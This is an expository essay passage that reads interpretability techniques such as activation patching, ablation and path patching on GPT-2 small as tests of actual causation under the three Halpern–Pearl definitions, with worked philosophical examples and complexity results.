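# Freezing other components in neural network interpretability, read as the witness in Halpern–Pearl actual causation

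## Neural networks as causal models, and what it means to freeze a part

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change one part while the network runs and record the effect on the output. Actual causation is an older subject, studied in philosophy, law and computer science, and concerns whether one event brought about another on a particular occasion. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave it an influential family of formal definitions, which allow some facts to be held fixed while testing whether an event was a cause. Interpretability researchers also hold parts of a network fixed, but mostly for reasons of their own, and few of their papers mention Halpern and Pearl. Applying the definitions to interpretability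 experiments is therefore an interpretation, though a natural one because both fields use the same kind of model.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reliably completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name, here "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one of these heads caused the answer on this prompt. The obvious test is to overwrite the head's output with something uninformative and see whether the answer changes. But later heads take this head's output as part of their input, so they will change too unless the researcher freezes them at their original values. Whether the test identifies the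 head as a cause can depend on whether the later heads are frozen.

### Structural equations

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a situation with a set of variables. The exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Every endogenous variable has a structural equation that computes its value from the values of other variables. A context is one setting of the exogenous variables. If the equations contain no loops, they can be solved in order, so the context determines exactly one value for each endogenous variable.

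Halpern's example models a forest fire with three endogenous variables, each either 0 or 1: lightning (L), a match dropped by an arsonist (MD) and the fire (FF). An exogenous variable determines whether the lightning strikes and whether the match is dropped. Either is enough to start a fire, so FF = 1 whenever L = 1 or MD = 1. In the context considered here, both happen.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. If we set MD to 0, lightning still strikes because its equation has not changed, and the forest still burns. A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have occurred, with nothing else held fixed, so the match is not a but-for cause here. If the forest needed both lightning and the match to burn, the same intervention would prevent the fire, and the match would be a but-for cause. Intervening on an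 effect does not change its causes, so setting FF to 0 does not affect the lightning.

A neural network fits this scheme with little adjustment. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small one as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂). The input X is exogenous. The activations H₁ and H₂ (the numbers the layers compute) and the output Y are endogenous, and nothing inside is random. Setting a neuron to zero is an intervention in Halpern's sense. In most uses of causal models, the equations have to be guessed or estimated from data, but a network's equations are its program. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, likewise contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small-scale variables nobody can measure and set exactly.

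The analyst must still choose which quantities to count as variables, and any verdict about causation is relative to that choice. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), lists single neurons, attention heads, whole layers and directions in the space of activations, each with its own drawbacks.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The prompt, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), is the context. Each token position starts with a vector of numbers, and 12 layers add to it in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any point it equals the starting vector plus the output of every earlier component. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which run in parallel, followed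 by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately.

An attention head computes an attention pattern, the weights A(i, j) that set how much each position i reads from each earlier position j, and uses it to copy content between positions. The head's output at position i is the sum over j of A(i, j) times a fixed linear transformation of the residual stream at j. Elhage and colleagues show that the pattern and the copying are separable, so one can hold the pattern fixed and let the copied content vary, or the reverse.

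In Wang and colleagues' account, "name mover" heads at the last position attend mainly to the name that should come next and copy it to the output. Earlier "S-inhibition" heads steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Holding the name movers' attention patterns fixed blocks this influence.

Before each attention layer and each MLP, and once more at the end, the model normalizes the stream vector by subtracting its mean and dividing by a measure of its spread. This divisor, the normalization scale, depends on everything in the stream, so changing one head's output slightly rescales all the other contributions. After the last normalization, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary.

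Wang and colleagues measure the behaviour by the logit difference, which here is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

### Patching and ablation

Patching needs two runs. In the clean run the model processes the prompt that shows the behaviour, and in the corrupted run it processes a changed prompt that does not. The researcher stores the activations of one run and copies a chosen one into the other. What this can reveal depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, go through several corruptions of the sentence about John and Mary, of which these are four:

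| Names in the changed prompt, in order | What patching then traces |
|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | The answer's identity and its position in the sentence |
| Mary, John, Mary | The answer's identity only, since its position stays the same |
| Alice, Mary, John | Whether a name occurs twice at all |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Everything the task needs |

A head that registers only the answer's position would show up under the first corruption but not the second. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, says that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task.

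Activations can be copied in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, and denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to see what restores it. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents the field's two basic tests in these terms: removing a component tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient.

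Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noising and denoising are not symmetric. If a later component needs only one of two inputs, as a forest fire needs only lightning or a match, noising either input alone has no effect, but denoising either one does. If it needs both inputs, the pattern reverses. In causal-model terms, the two procedures differ in which run counts as the actual occasion. Noising tests what the answer "Mary" depended on in the clean run. Denoising starts from the corrupted run, so strictly it tests what that run's failure depended on, and that failure is a different event that may have different causes.

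Ablation replaces an activation to remove its information. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Wang and colleagues found this noisy in practice and object that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. They use mean ablation instead, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of sentences. Their reference sentences contain three unrelated names, and they average only over sentences built from the same template. The average keeps the grammar and the fact that a head is outputting some name, but loses which name it is and whether any name occurred twice. Resample ablation takes the value from a single different input, so it is similar to noising. A researcher can also use any of these replacement values for the components held fixed while testing another.

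### Direct and total effects

Geiger and colleagues define two effects of changing a variable, which differ in how they treat later components. The total effect is the change in the output when the model recomputes everything downstream. The direct effect around an intermediate variable, or mediator, is the change in the output when the mediator stays at the value it had before the change. Freezing a component here means holding it at a stored value instead of letting the model recompute it after an intervention.

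A toy example shows how much the total and direct effects can differ. Suppose head A has the value 1, a backup head computes B = 1 − A, and the output is A + B. Normally, B is 0 and the output is 1. If we set A to 0 and recompute B, B rises to 1, so the output stays at 1 and the total effect is zero. If we instead freeze B at 0 when we set A to 0, the output falls to 0, so the direct effect is −1.

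GPT-2 small behaves somewhat like this. Wang and colleagues used path patching, which freezes other heads so that a change reaches only chosen later components, to identify three name mover heads with large direct effects on the logit difference. When they ablated all three at once without freezing the rest of the model, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated.

The same reversal occurs outside neural networks. In a worked example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), holding a failed check at its factual value reveals gender as a cause of the outcome, while recomputing the check hides it. No choice of frozen variables makes credit a cause, so freezing does not make every variable a cause.

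Published descriptions often don't specify precisely which effect an experiment measured. Ordinary activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe it, affects every later layer, so it measures the patched head's total effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls the same quantity an indirect effect, which is also correct because it is the part of the prompt's influence that passes through the head. *HydraHead* (2026) describes activation patching as leaving all other components at their clean values, and calls the result a direct effect. Taken literally, that is a different experiment, with every later head frozen. Checking what an experiment recomputed is a safer way to identify the effect than relying on the name a paper gives it.

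### One output or a whole task

Philosophers distinguish general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about actual causes, such as "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer". Halpern's definitions concern actual causes, but interpretability papers mostly report something closer to general claims. For example, Wang and colleagues average each path-patching result over more than 200 pairs of sentences and draw conclusions about the task as a whole.

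Asiaee makes explicit what such an average refers to. For a single pair of prompts the recovery score is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is a measure of behaviour such as the logit difference, and the result is cut off at 0 and 1. The published figure estimates the mean of this score over some population of prompts and interventions, and changing either population changes the claim. The mean also discards information that a verdict about one output needs. A mean recovery of 0.5 could come from a head that restores half the logit difference on every prompt, or from one that restores all of it on half the prompts and none on the rest.

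Getting from a score to an actual cause requires a yes-or-no outcome. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) compute Halpern–Pearl causes of single predictions over a network's input features. They define the outcome as the prediction falling inside a chosen set, and treat that set as a modelling choice. The choice matters for the sentence about John and Mary if, for example, a patch lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1. If the outcome is that "Mary" scores above "John", it still holds after the patch, so the patch has not shown the head to be a cause. If the outcome is a difference of at least 3, the patch has removed it.

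### What to freeze, and at which values

Halpern's 2015 definition lets a researcher test a candidate cause while other variables stay "frozen" at their actual values. Wang and colleagues use the same verb for what they do to attention heads. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) gives an example even closer to interpretability practice, in which a person's gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the person is. To isolate the effect through salary, Halpern and Pass change gender and fix perceived reliability, which is not on that path, at its actual value.

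Even a small model allows a large number of possible tests. Strobel and colleagues let every variable other than the candidate cause either stay at its actual value or follow its equation. One of the name movers, for example, is a head in the tenth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Freezing earlier components at their clean values makes no difference, because a change to this head never reaches them. The 24 heads, 3 MLPs and 6 normalization steps downstream can each be frozen or not, which allows 2³³ combinations, or about 8.6 billion. Splitting heads into their attention patterns and copied content would allow even more.

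That count assumes every frozen component keeps its value from the clean run. Allowing means, zeros and values from other prompts would add many more combinations. In practice researchers use a handful. Ordinary patching recomputes everything downstream, while Wang and colleagues' path patching freezes the other heads but recomputes MLPs and normalization. Before the result can support the claim that this head caused "Mary", we need to settle which components a researcher may freeze and at which values.

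## The Halpern–Pearl definitions and what they let us hold fixed

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and both aim perfectly. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Most people would say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's didn't. But neither throw passes the but-for test, the standard test for causation in law, because if either person hadn't thrown, the other's rock would have shattered the bottle.

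Philosophers call this preemption. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) discusses a case closer to GPT-2's backup heads. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee doesn't. Let T = 1 if the trainee shoots, S = 1 if the supervisor shoots and V = 1 if the victim dies. Then S = 1 − T, and V = 1 if either of them shoots. Setting T to 0 doesn't save the victim, because S becomes 1. If we also hold S at its actual value of 0, the victim survives, which is why Hitchcock counts the trainee's shot as a cause. The toy head A and its backup B in the previous section follow the same pattern.

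But this kind of reasoning needs limits. If we hold fixed that Suzy doesn't throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy, so his throw would count as a cause too. The three versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition place different limits on what we may hold fixed.

### The three conditions

Write M for the causal model, u for the context, X = x for the candidate cause and φ for the outcome. X may be one variable or several. The formula (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context, and [Y ← y]φ means that φ would be true if we intervened to set Y to y. In every version, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

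- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- **AC2:** The outcome depends on X under some permitted contingency. The versions differ only here.
- **AC3:** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 rules out causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause. In a network, ten heads are not jointly a cause under AC3 if two of them satisfy the other conditions on their own.

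### Three versions of AC2

The original definition dates from a 2001 conference paper, online as Halpern and Pearl (2013), *Causes and Explanations*. The updated definition comes from the 2005 journal version, online as Halpern and Pearl (2008), *Causes and Explanations*. Halpern published the modified definition in 2015.

**Original.** Divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z. Informally, Z contains the process that leads from the cause to the outcome, and W contains everything else. AC2 holds if there is some such division, some alternative value x′ for X and some setting w of W for which both of these are true:

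AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z

The symbol z* stands for the actual values of the variables in Z′. AC2(a) is the but-for test under a contingency, and it requires that changing X removes the outcome when W is set to w. The values in w need not be the actual values of W. AC2(b) is a sufficiency check, which requires the outcome to occur when X has its actual value and W is still set to w, even if we also return some of the variables in Z to their actual values. If the outcome does not occur, the contingency might have interfered with the process we wanted to test.

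**Updated.** AC2(a) stays the same, and the sufficiency check becomes stricter:

AC2(bᵘ): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

The outcome must now hold even if we impose only part of the contingency and let the remaining variables in W follow their equations.

**Modified.** A single condition replaces both parts. There must be a set W and an alternative value x′ such that

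AC2(aᵐ): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ

where w* is the actual value of W. We may freeze any variables we like, but only at the values they really had. This makes a sufficiency check unnecessary. If X has its actual value and every frozen variable does too, nothing has changed, so the equations give back the actual situation, in which φ is true by AC1.

Halpern and Pearl noticed this in 2005. They described "freezing" variables at their actual values, credited this restriction to Hitchcock, and pointed out that it automatically satisfies the sufficiency check. They rejected it because they thought some causes show up only when other variables take non-actual values. Halpern later argued for the restriction on the grounds that people defend the verdict about Suzy by pointing out that her rock actually hit the bottle and Billy's didn't.

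The triple (W, w, x′) is called a witness. It lists the variables we held fixed, the values we held them at, and the value we changed the candidate cause to. For a but-for cause, W can be empty, and such a cause qualifies under all three versions of the definition.

In a noising experiment, the clean run is the actual occasion, so the modified definition permits freezing later heads at their clean values as a contingency. It generally does not permit setting them to zero or to a mean.

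The restriction doesn't apply to x′, the new value of the candidate cause. A researcher can overwrite the head under test with zeros, a mean or an activation from another prompt, provided the causal model includes the replacement as a possible value. The choice of possible values can change what counts as a cause. Hitchcock describes a terrorist who detonates a bomb with his left hand because a dog has bitten his right. The bite didn't cause the explosion, since without it he would have used his right hand. But if we allow a third possibility, in which the dog mauls him so badly that he can't press the button, the explosion does depend on what the dog did. Similarly, overwriting a head with an extreme enough vector could change almost any answer, so a causal claim about the head needs a sensible range of replacement values.

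### The rock throwers, worked through

The simplest model of the story has three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = ST ∨ BT. The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". This model treats Suzy and Billy identically, so no definition could tell them apart. Halpern and Pearl add SH (Suzy's rock hits) and BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle):

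SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬SH, BS = SH ∨ BH

The following settings are enough to work through both the updated and the modified definition:

| Situation | ST | SH | BT | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, the rest recomputed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, BH frozen at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw, the rest recomputed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
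| Neither throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the updated definition, we can show that Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy doesn't throw, so W = {BT} and w = 0. If Suzy doesn't throw either, the bottle stays whole, which satisfies AC2(a). The sufficiency check also succeeds, because if Suzy throws, her rock hits and the bottle shatters, even if we let Billy throw after all or return SH or BH to its actual value.

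Billy's throw fails the same test. If Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters exactly when Billy throws, so AC2(a) holds. But the sufficiency check also requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws and we return BH to its actual value of 0. It doesn't, because neither rock hits. Other contingencies fail too. Billy's throw can affect the bottle only through BH, so we have to leave BH free to respond, and we have to stop Suzy's rock from hitting or the bottle will shatter regardless. Returning BH to 0 then always leaves the bottle whole.

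The modified definition gives the same verdicts with less work. If we freeze BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw was a cause. Those two settings are the witness. Setting BT to 0 changes no other variable, whichever variables we freeze at their actual values, so the bottle still shatters and Billy's throw was not a cause.

Both arguments rely on the same row of the table, in which Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does and his rock misses. Under the modified definition, this row shows that Suzy's throw was a cause, and under the updated definition, it shows that Billy's wasn't. The situation is odd because Billy's aim is perfect and nothing is in the way, and some philosophers would give less weight to contingencies this abnormal.

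Halpern and Pearl also give a model without SH and BH, to address the objection that these variables build in the answer. It records only whether a rock hits at each moment and whether the bottle is already broken, and Suzy's throw still comes out as the cause. They do accept that a model needs some variable whose value depends on which candidate was the real cause. In a murder trial, this could be the side on which the bullet entered. In a network, it might be the activation of a backup head. If we treat a whole layer as one variable, and it contains both the head and its backup, we can't freeze the backup separately.

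### Two sufficient causes

The forest fire from the previous section, FF = L ∨ MD, has a different structure because neither the lightning (L) nor the match (MD) preempts the other.

Under the original and updated definitions, the lightning (L = 1) and the dropped match (MD = 1) are each a cause of the fire. If we set MD to 0, the fire depends on the lightning, and with lightning the forest burns whether or not we restore MD to 1, so the lightning counts as a cause. The same holds for the match. The modified definition doesn't allow us to set MD to 0, because it only lets us freeze variables at their actual values. If we freeze MD at 1, the forest burns whatever we do to L. We have to change both variables to prevent the fire, so the cause is the conjunction L = 1 ∧ MD = 1. Halpern calls each event *part of a cause*.

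If the fire had needed both the lightning and the match, each would be a but-for cause and therefore a cause under every version of the definition. Halpern considers the modified definition's ability to distinguish these two kinds of fire an advantage, though he grants that one might also want to call the lightning a cause in both.

If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, noising one while freezing the other at its clean value doesn't change the answer, because the frozen head preserves it. To find the cause under the modified definition, the researcher has to noise both heads together.

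Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, doesn't accept the joint cause as a legitimate treatment of these cases. Fischer thinks the search for one correct definition is a mistake, and distinguishes three concepts by what it would take to prevent the outcome:

- For a *total* cause, removing the cause is enough.
- For a *path-changing* cause, we must also stop the changes that its removal sets off, as when we restrain the supervisor as well as the trainee.
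- For a *contributing* cause, we may have to remove several causes independently, as with the lightning and the match.

These correspond roughly to but-for causation, the modified definition and the updated definition. Fischer argues that a causal claim should tell people where to intervene and whether one intervention will be enough. This seems a good reason to distinguish the concepts in interpretability too. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a model needs to know whether ablating a head will be enough or a backup will take over, but a path-changing cause may satisfy someone who wants to know how the model produced its answer.

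Under the modified definition, what counts as a cause of the fire also depends on how finely we describe it. Suppose we add a variable for a fire started by the match alone, MO = MD ∧ ¬L, and write FF = L ∨ MO. The forest burns in the same circumstances as before. But the actual value of MO is 0, and if we freeze it there and remove the lightning, there is no fire. The lightning is now a cause on its own, and the match isn't part of any cause. If we instead add separate variables for a fire from lightning alone, from the match alone and from both, the lightning and the match each become causes.

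Halpern regards this as a feature, because the choice of variables reflects which differences between fires we care about. It is more of a problem for interpretability, because two researchers can describe the same network with different variables, agree about its output on every prompt and still disagree about which part caused an answer.

### Spurious causes from non-actual values

Hopkins and Pearl found the case that led to the updated definition. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun:

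D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does, so the prisoner dies (A = 1, B = 0, C = 1). Clearly, C's shot is a cause of the death and A's loading B's gun isn't, since nobody fired that gun.

But A = 1 is a cause under the original definition. If W = {B, C} is set so that B shoots and C doesn't, the prisoner dies if A loads the gun and survives if A doesn't, so AC2(a) and AC2(b) both hold. This contingency replaces the process that killed the prisoner with one that never happened.

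The stricter sufficiency check rules this out because it also requires the prisoner to die if we impose only part of the contingency. If we stop C from shooting but leave B alone, B doesn't shoot, and the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun. AC2(bᵘ) fails, so A = 1 isn't a cause. It isn't a cause under the modified definition either, because C really did shoot, so changing A makes no difference whichever variables we freeze at their actual values.

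Attention heads could produce a similar error, because they multiply content by an attention weight. Suppose a name is present in the prompt but the relevant head gives it almost no weight. A researcher ablates the heads that supplied the answer and patches in an attention pattern from another prompt that does attend to the name. The output may now depend on the name's content, just as the prisoner's death came to depend on A. If the researcher ablates those heads without patching in the new pattern, the answer disappears, which shows that the name wasn't supporting it in the clean run.

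Even the stricter check accepts some spurious causes. Halpern gives an example, due to Weslake, of a lamp with three switches that can each be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and the lamp is on because B and C are both at −1. If B had been at 1, the lamp would be on with A at 1 and off with A at 0. With A at 1, the lamp also stays on if we return B to −1, so A's position passes the sufficiency check and counts as a cause under the updated definition. It isn't a cause under the modified definition, because B and C match at their actual values wherever A is set.

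The intuition here depends partly on the story. Halpern notes that the same equation describes a lamp that comes on when some position is unused. The unused position is 0, partly because A isn't there, so calling A a cause now seems reasonable. He adds variables for the mechanism in this version of the story, and A then becomes a cause under the modified definition as well.

His example of two polluting companies shows what happens when causes come in amounts. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. The verdict depends on how much it takes to kill them:

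| Amount that kills the fish | Causes under the original and updated definitions | Causes under the modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company | Each company |
| 80 kg | A, and also B if A could have dumped an intermediate amount | A only |
| 50 kg | Each company | Only the two together |

In the 80-kilogram case, whether B is a cause under the updated definition depends on what else A could have dumped. If A could have dumped 50 kilograms, B is a cause, because B's 60 would then have made the difference. If A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, B isn't a cause.

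Heads that add to a logit difference are like these companies, with the chosen threshold in place of the lethal dose. A head's output can vary almost continuously, so there will usually be some intermediate value of a large contributor at which a small one becomes decisive. The updated definition could therefore count many heads as causes even though they had no bearing on whether the answer crossed the threshold. This favours freezing components at their actual values when asking what produced a particular answer, although that approach has counterexamples too.

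### Freezing everything off one path

The modified definition lets us freeze any set of variables, while Hitchcock's 2001 definition specifies which ones to freeze. We choose one route from the candidate cause to the outcome, then freeze every variable at its actual value if it lies on another route between them but not on the chosen one. If the outcome then depends on the candidate cause, the chosen route is *active*. An event is a cause if an active route connects it to the outcome in an appropriate model.

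In the assassin example, T can affect V directly or through S. To test the direct route, we hold S at 0, and the victim's death then depends on the trainee. Hitchcock's idea is that this isolates one route by cancelling whatever the change in T would have done along the others. Path patching has a similar aim.

In Halpern's notation, Mᴾ is the model M with every variable off the path P fixed at its actual value. Under Hitchcock's definition, X = x is a cause if it is a but-for cause in Mᴾ for some P. AC2(aᵐ) allows us to freeze the variables off P, so every cause under Hitchcock's definition is also a cause under the modified definition, given the same model.

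The reverse isn't true, as Halpern shows with four variables:

B = A, C = A, D = B ∨ C

In the actual situation, A, B, C and D all equal 1. Setting A to 0 makes B, C and D all 0, so A = 1 is a but-for cause of D = 1. A affects D by two routes, one through B and one through C. To test the route through B, we have to freeze C at 1, which keeps D at 1 even when A is set to 0. Freezing B to test the route through C does the same. Neither route is active, so the definition doesn't count A = 1 as a cause, although we would have found that it is one by freezing nothing.

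Freezing more components makes a test more specific, but it can also hide a cause. This could easily happen in a network where an early head supplies information to two later heads, either of which is enough for the right answer. Testing each route with the other frozen would show no effect on the answer, but ablating the early head would change it.

Under Hitchcock's definition, neither lightning nor a match counts as a cause of a fire when each is sufficient to start it, either. His weaker version for such cases lets variables off the route take non-actual values as long as this doesn't change the values along the route. He calls the values that meet this condition the *redundancy range*, and admits that the weaker version is less intuitive.

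Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, considers a very similar definition, which he calls the H-account. As Halpern presents it, X = x is a cause of an outcome if there is a path between them and a setting w of some variables W off the path such that

- the outcome depends on X when W is set to w, as in AC2(a), and
- setting W to w, with X unchanged, leaves every variable on the path at its actual value.

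The second requirement is stronger than the sufficiency checks in the original and updated definitions, which require only that the outcome stay the same, and it rules out too much. Suppose two people vote for a measure, a machine counts the votes as M = V₁ + V₂, and the measure passes if M ≥ 1. To show that the first vote was a cause, we would suppose that the second person had voted against. But the count would then be 1 instead of 2. Since the count lies on the path from the first vote to the outcome, the H-account doesn't allow this contingency, and neither vote is a cause. Under the updated definition both votes are causes, because the measure still passes with a count of 1. Under the modified definition they are a joint cause.

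Halpern and Pearl's general reason for not requiring the path to stay exactly the same is that a change in one variable can always produce some slight change in another. This is normal in a transformer, where a new value for one head usually shifts the values of many later components. A condition like the H-account's would exclude nearly every non-actual contingency in a transformer, including harmless ones.

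Hall objects that structural-equation accounts leave out the difference between an object's default state and departures from it, and he proposes a new theory to fix the omission. Hitchcock (2009), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, answers the criticism and gives counterexamples to Hall's theory.

### How the versions are related

By Halpern's Theorem 2.3, if X = x is part or all of a cause under the modified definition, then it is a cause under both earlier definitions, the original and the updated.

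The forest fire shows how the proof works. The lightning and the match are a joint cause under the modified definition. To show that the lightning alone is a cause under the original definition, we move the match into the contingency and set it to its value from the joint test, MD = 0. Removing the lightning now prevents the fire, as AC2(a) requires. We also need the fire to occur when the lightning is present and the match isn't. If it didn't, removing the match while freezing the lightning at its actual value would prevent the fire. The match would then be a cause on its own, so the joint cause wouldn't be minimal, as AC3 requires. AC3 therefore guarantees the sufficiency that the modified definition doesn't explicitly require. The general proof uses the same argument for any subset of variables that we return to their actual values.

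So in an interpretability experiment, a positive result obtained by freezing components at their actual values holds under all three definitions. If the result depends on freezing them at zeros, means or values from other prompts, it needs a sufficiency check, and even if it passes, the component being tested may not be a cause, or part of one, under the modified definition.

### How hard it is to find a witness

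To check a proposed witness against AC2 under the modified definition, we change X, freeze W and solve the equations once, which for a neural network means one run. Finding a witness can be much harder, because there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which of n variables to freeze.

Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes", and NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. One of them is deciding whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables. Halpern shows that choosing what to freeze can be equivalent to solving this problem.

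We can turn any formula with variables X₁ to Xₙ into a causal model in which X₀ is 0, each of the other variables copies X₀, and Y = 1 if X₀ = 1 and the formula is true. All the variables, including Y, start at 0. If we set X₀ to 1, each Xᵢ also becomes 1 unless we freeze it at its actual value of 0. Choosing which variables to freeze is therefore the same as choosing which to make false, so X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0 exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. For example, if the formula is "X₁ and not X₂", setting X₀ to 1 changes Y only if we freeze X₂ but not X₁.

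Joint causes are harder to check, because we also have to show that no smaller part of the cause is itself a cause. This minimality check is a coNP question, since one smaller cause is enough to refute minimality, but confirming it means ruling out every smaller part. The combined problem is complete for the class Dᴾ, which pairs an NP question with a coNP question.

The older definitions are generally harder still. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, report earlier work showing that checking causality under the original definition is NP-complete when all variables are binary, but complete for the higher class Σ₂ᴾ in general. They prove that checking it under the updated definition is complete for D₂ᴾ, the counterpart of Dᴾ one level up. Much of the extra difficulty comes from the sufficiency check, which requires us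 to confirm that the outcome survives every combination of partial changes to the contingency we found.

These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to analyse. They do explain why a positive result is more conclusive than a negative one. One successful freezing choice is enough to show that a head was a cause, but after an unsuccessful one, another choice might still succeed. For the name mover considered earlier, ruling out every witness by brute force would take a separate run for each of the billions of freezing combinations, repeated for each new replacement value.

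## Formal counterexamples to causal verdicts reached by freezing

Under the modified definition, one successful choice of what to freeze is enough to make a head a cause. Philosophers use short stories to test whether such a definition matches the ordinary meaning of "cause". Most people agree on the verdict in each story, and anyone who defends a definition with a different verdict has to explain the mismatch. The stories rarely need more than a handful of variables, so we can also treat them as small circuits and calculate what each way of freezing would show.

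### An antidote that prompts the poisoning

A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. The antidote is a cause of the survival under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, because if we freeze the poison at its actual value, in the coffee, the victim survives only with the antidote. Halpern, who takes the case from Hitchcock, thinks this verdict is unreasonable, since the antidote only neutralised a threat that it had brought about.

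As a circuit, let X be the antidote, T the poison and Y the victim's survival:

T = X, Y = 1 + X − T

In the actual run, X, T and Y all equal 1. If we set X to 0 and recompute T, then T falls to 0 and Y stays at 1, so the total effect of X is 0. If we instead freeze T at 1 and set X to 0, Y falls to 0, so X has an effect of 1.

In a language model, X could be a head that raises the score of "Mary" by one unit and also triggers a later head that lowers it by one unit. Freezing the later head at its clean value would reveal a direct effect of one unit, but ablating X and letting the rest of the model respond would leave the score unchanged.

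Hitchcock describes a similar case in which a hiker sees a boulder falling towards him, ducks and survives. To make the boulder's fall a cause of his survival, we hold fixed that the boulder is a metre from his head and suppose that it never fell. Hitchcock calls this reasoning correct but bizarre, and asks how the boulder got there if it never fell. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther likewise ask why Billy's rock would miss if his aim is perfect and Suzy never throws. They conclude that freezing wrongly counts the boulder's fall as a cause for the same reason that it correctly counts Suzy's throw as one.

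### The same circuit with a different verdict

A change of variable makes their point more exact. Let B = 1 − T, so that B is 1 when the coffee is free of poison. The bodyguard's circuit becomes

B = 1 − X, Y = X + B

These are the equations of the toy head A and its backup. If we replace the sum with "or", they are also the equations of the trainee assassin and the supervisor, and most people do call the trainee's shot a cause. They also fit a third story, in which a railway switch sends a train along one of two tracks that rejoin further on.

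| X = 1 | B = 1 − X, actually 0 | Y = 1 | Usual verdict on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trainee shoots | The supervisor shoots | The victim dies | Cause |
| The antidote goes in | The coffee is free of poison | The victim survives | Not a cause |
| The switch points right | The train takes the left-hand track | The train arrives | Not a cause |

No definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can agree with all three verdicts. In *Productive Actual Causation*, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) accept the consequence that any definition rejecting the switch must also reject a preempting cause when the model is this coarse.

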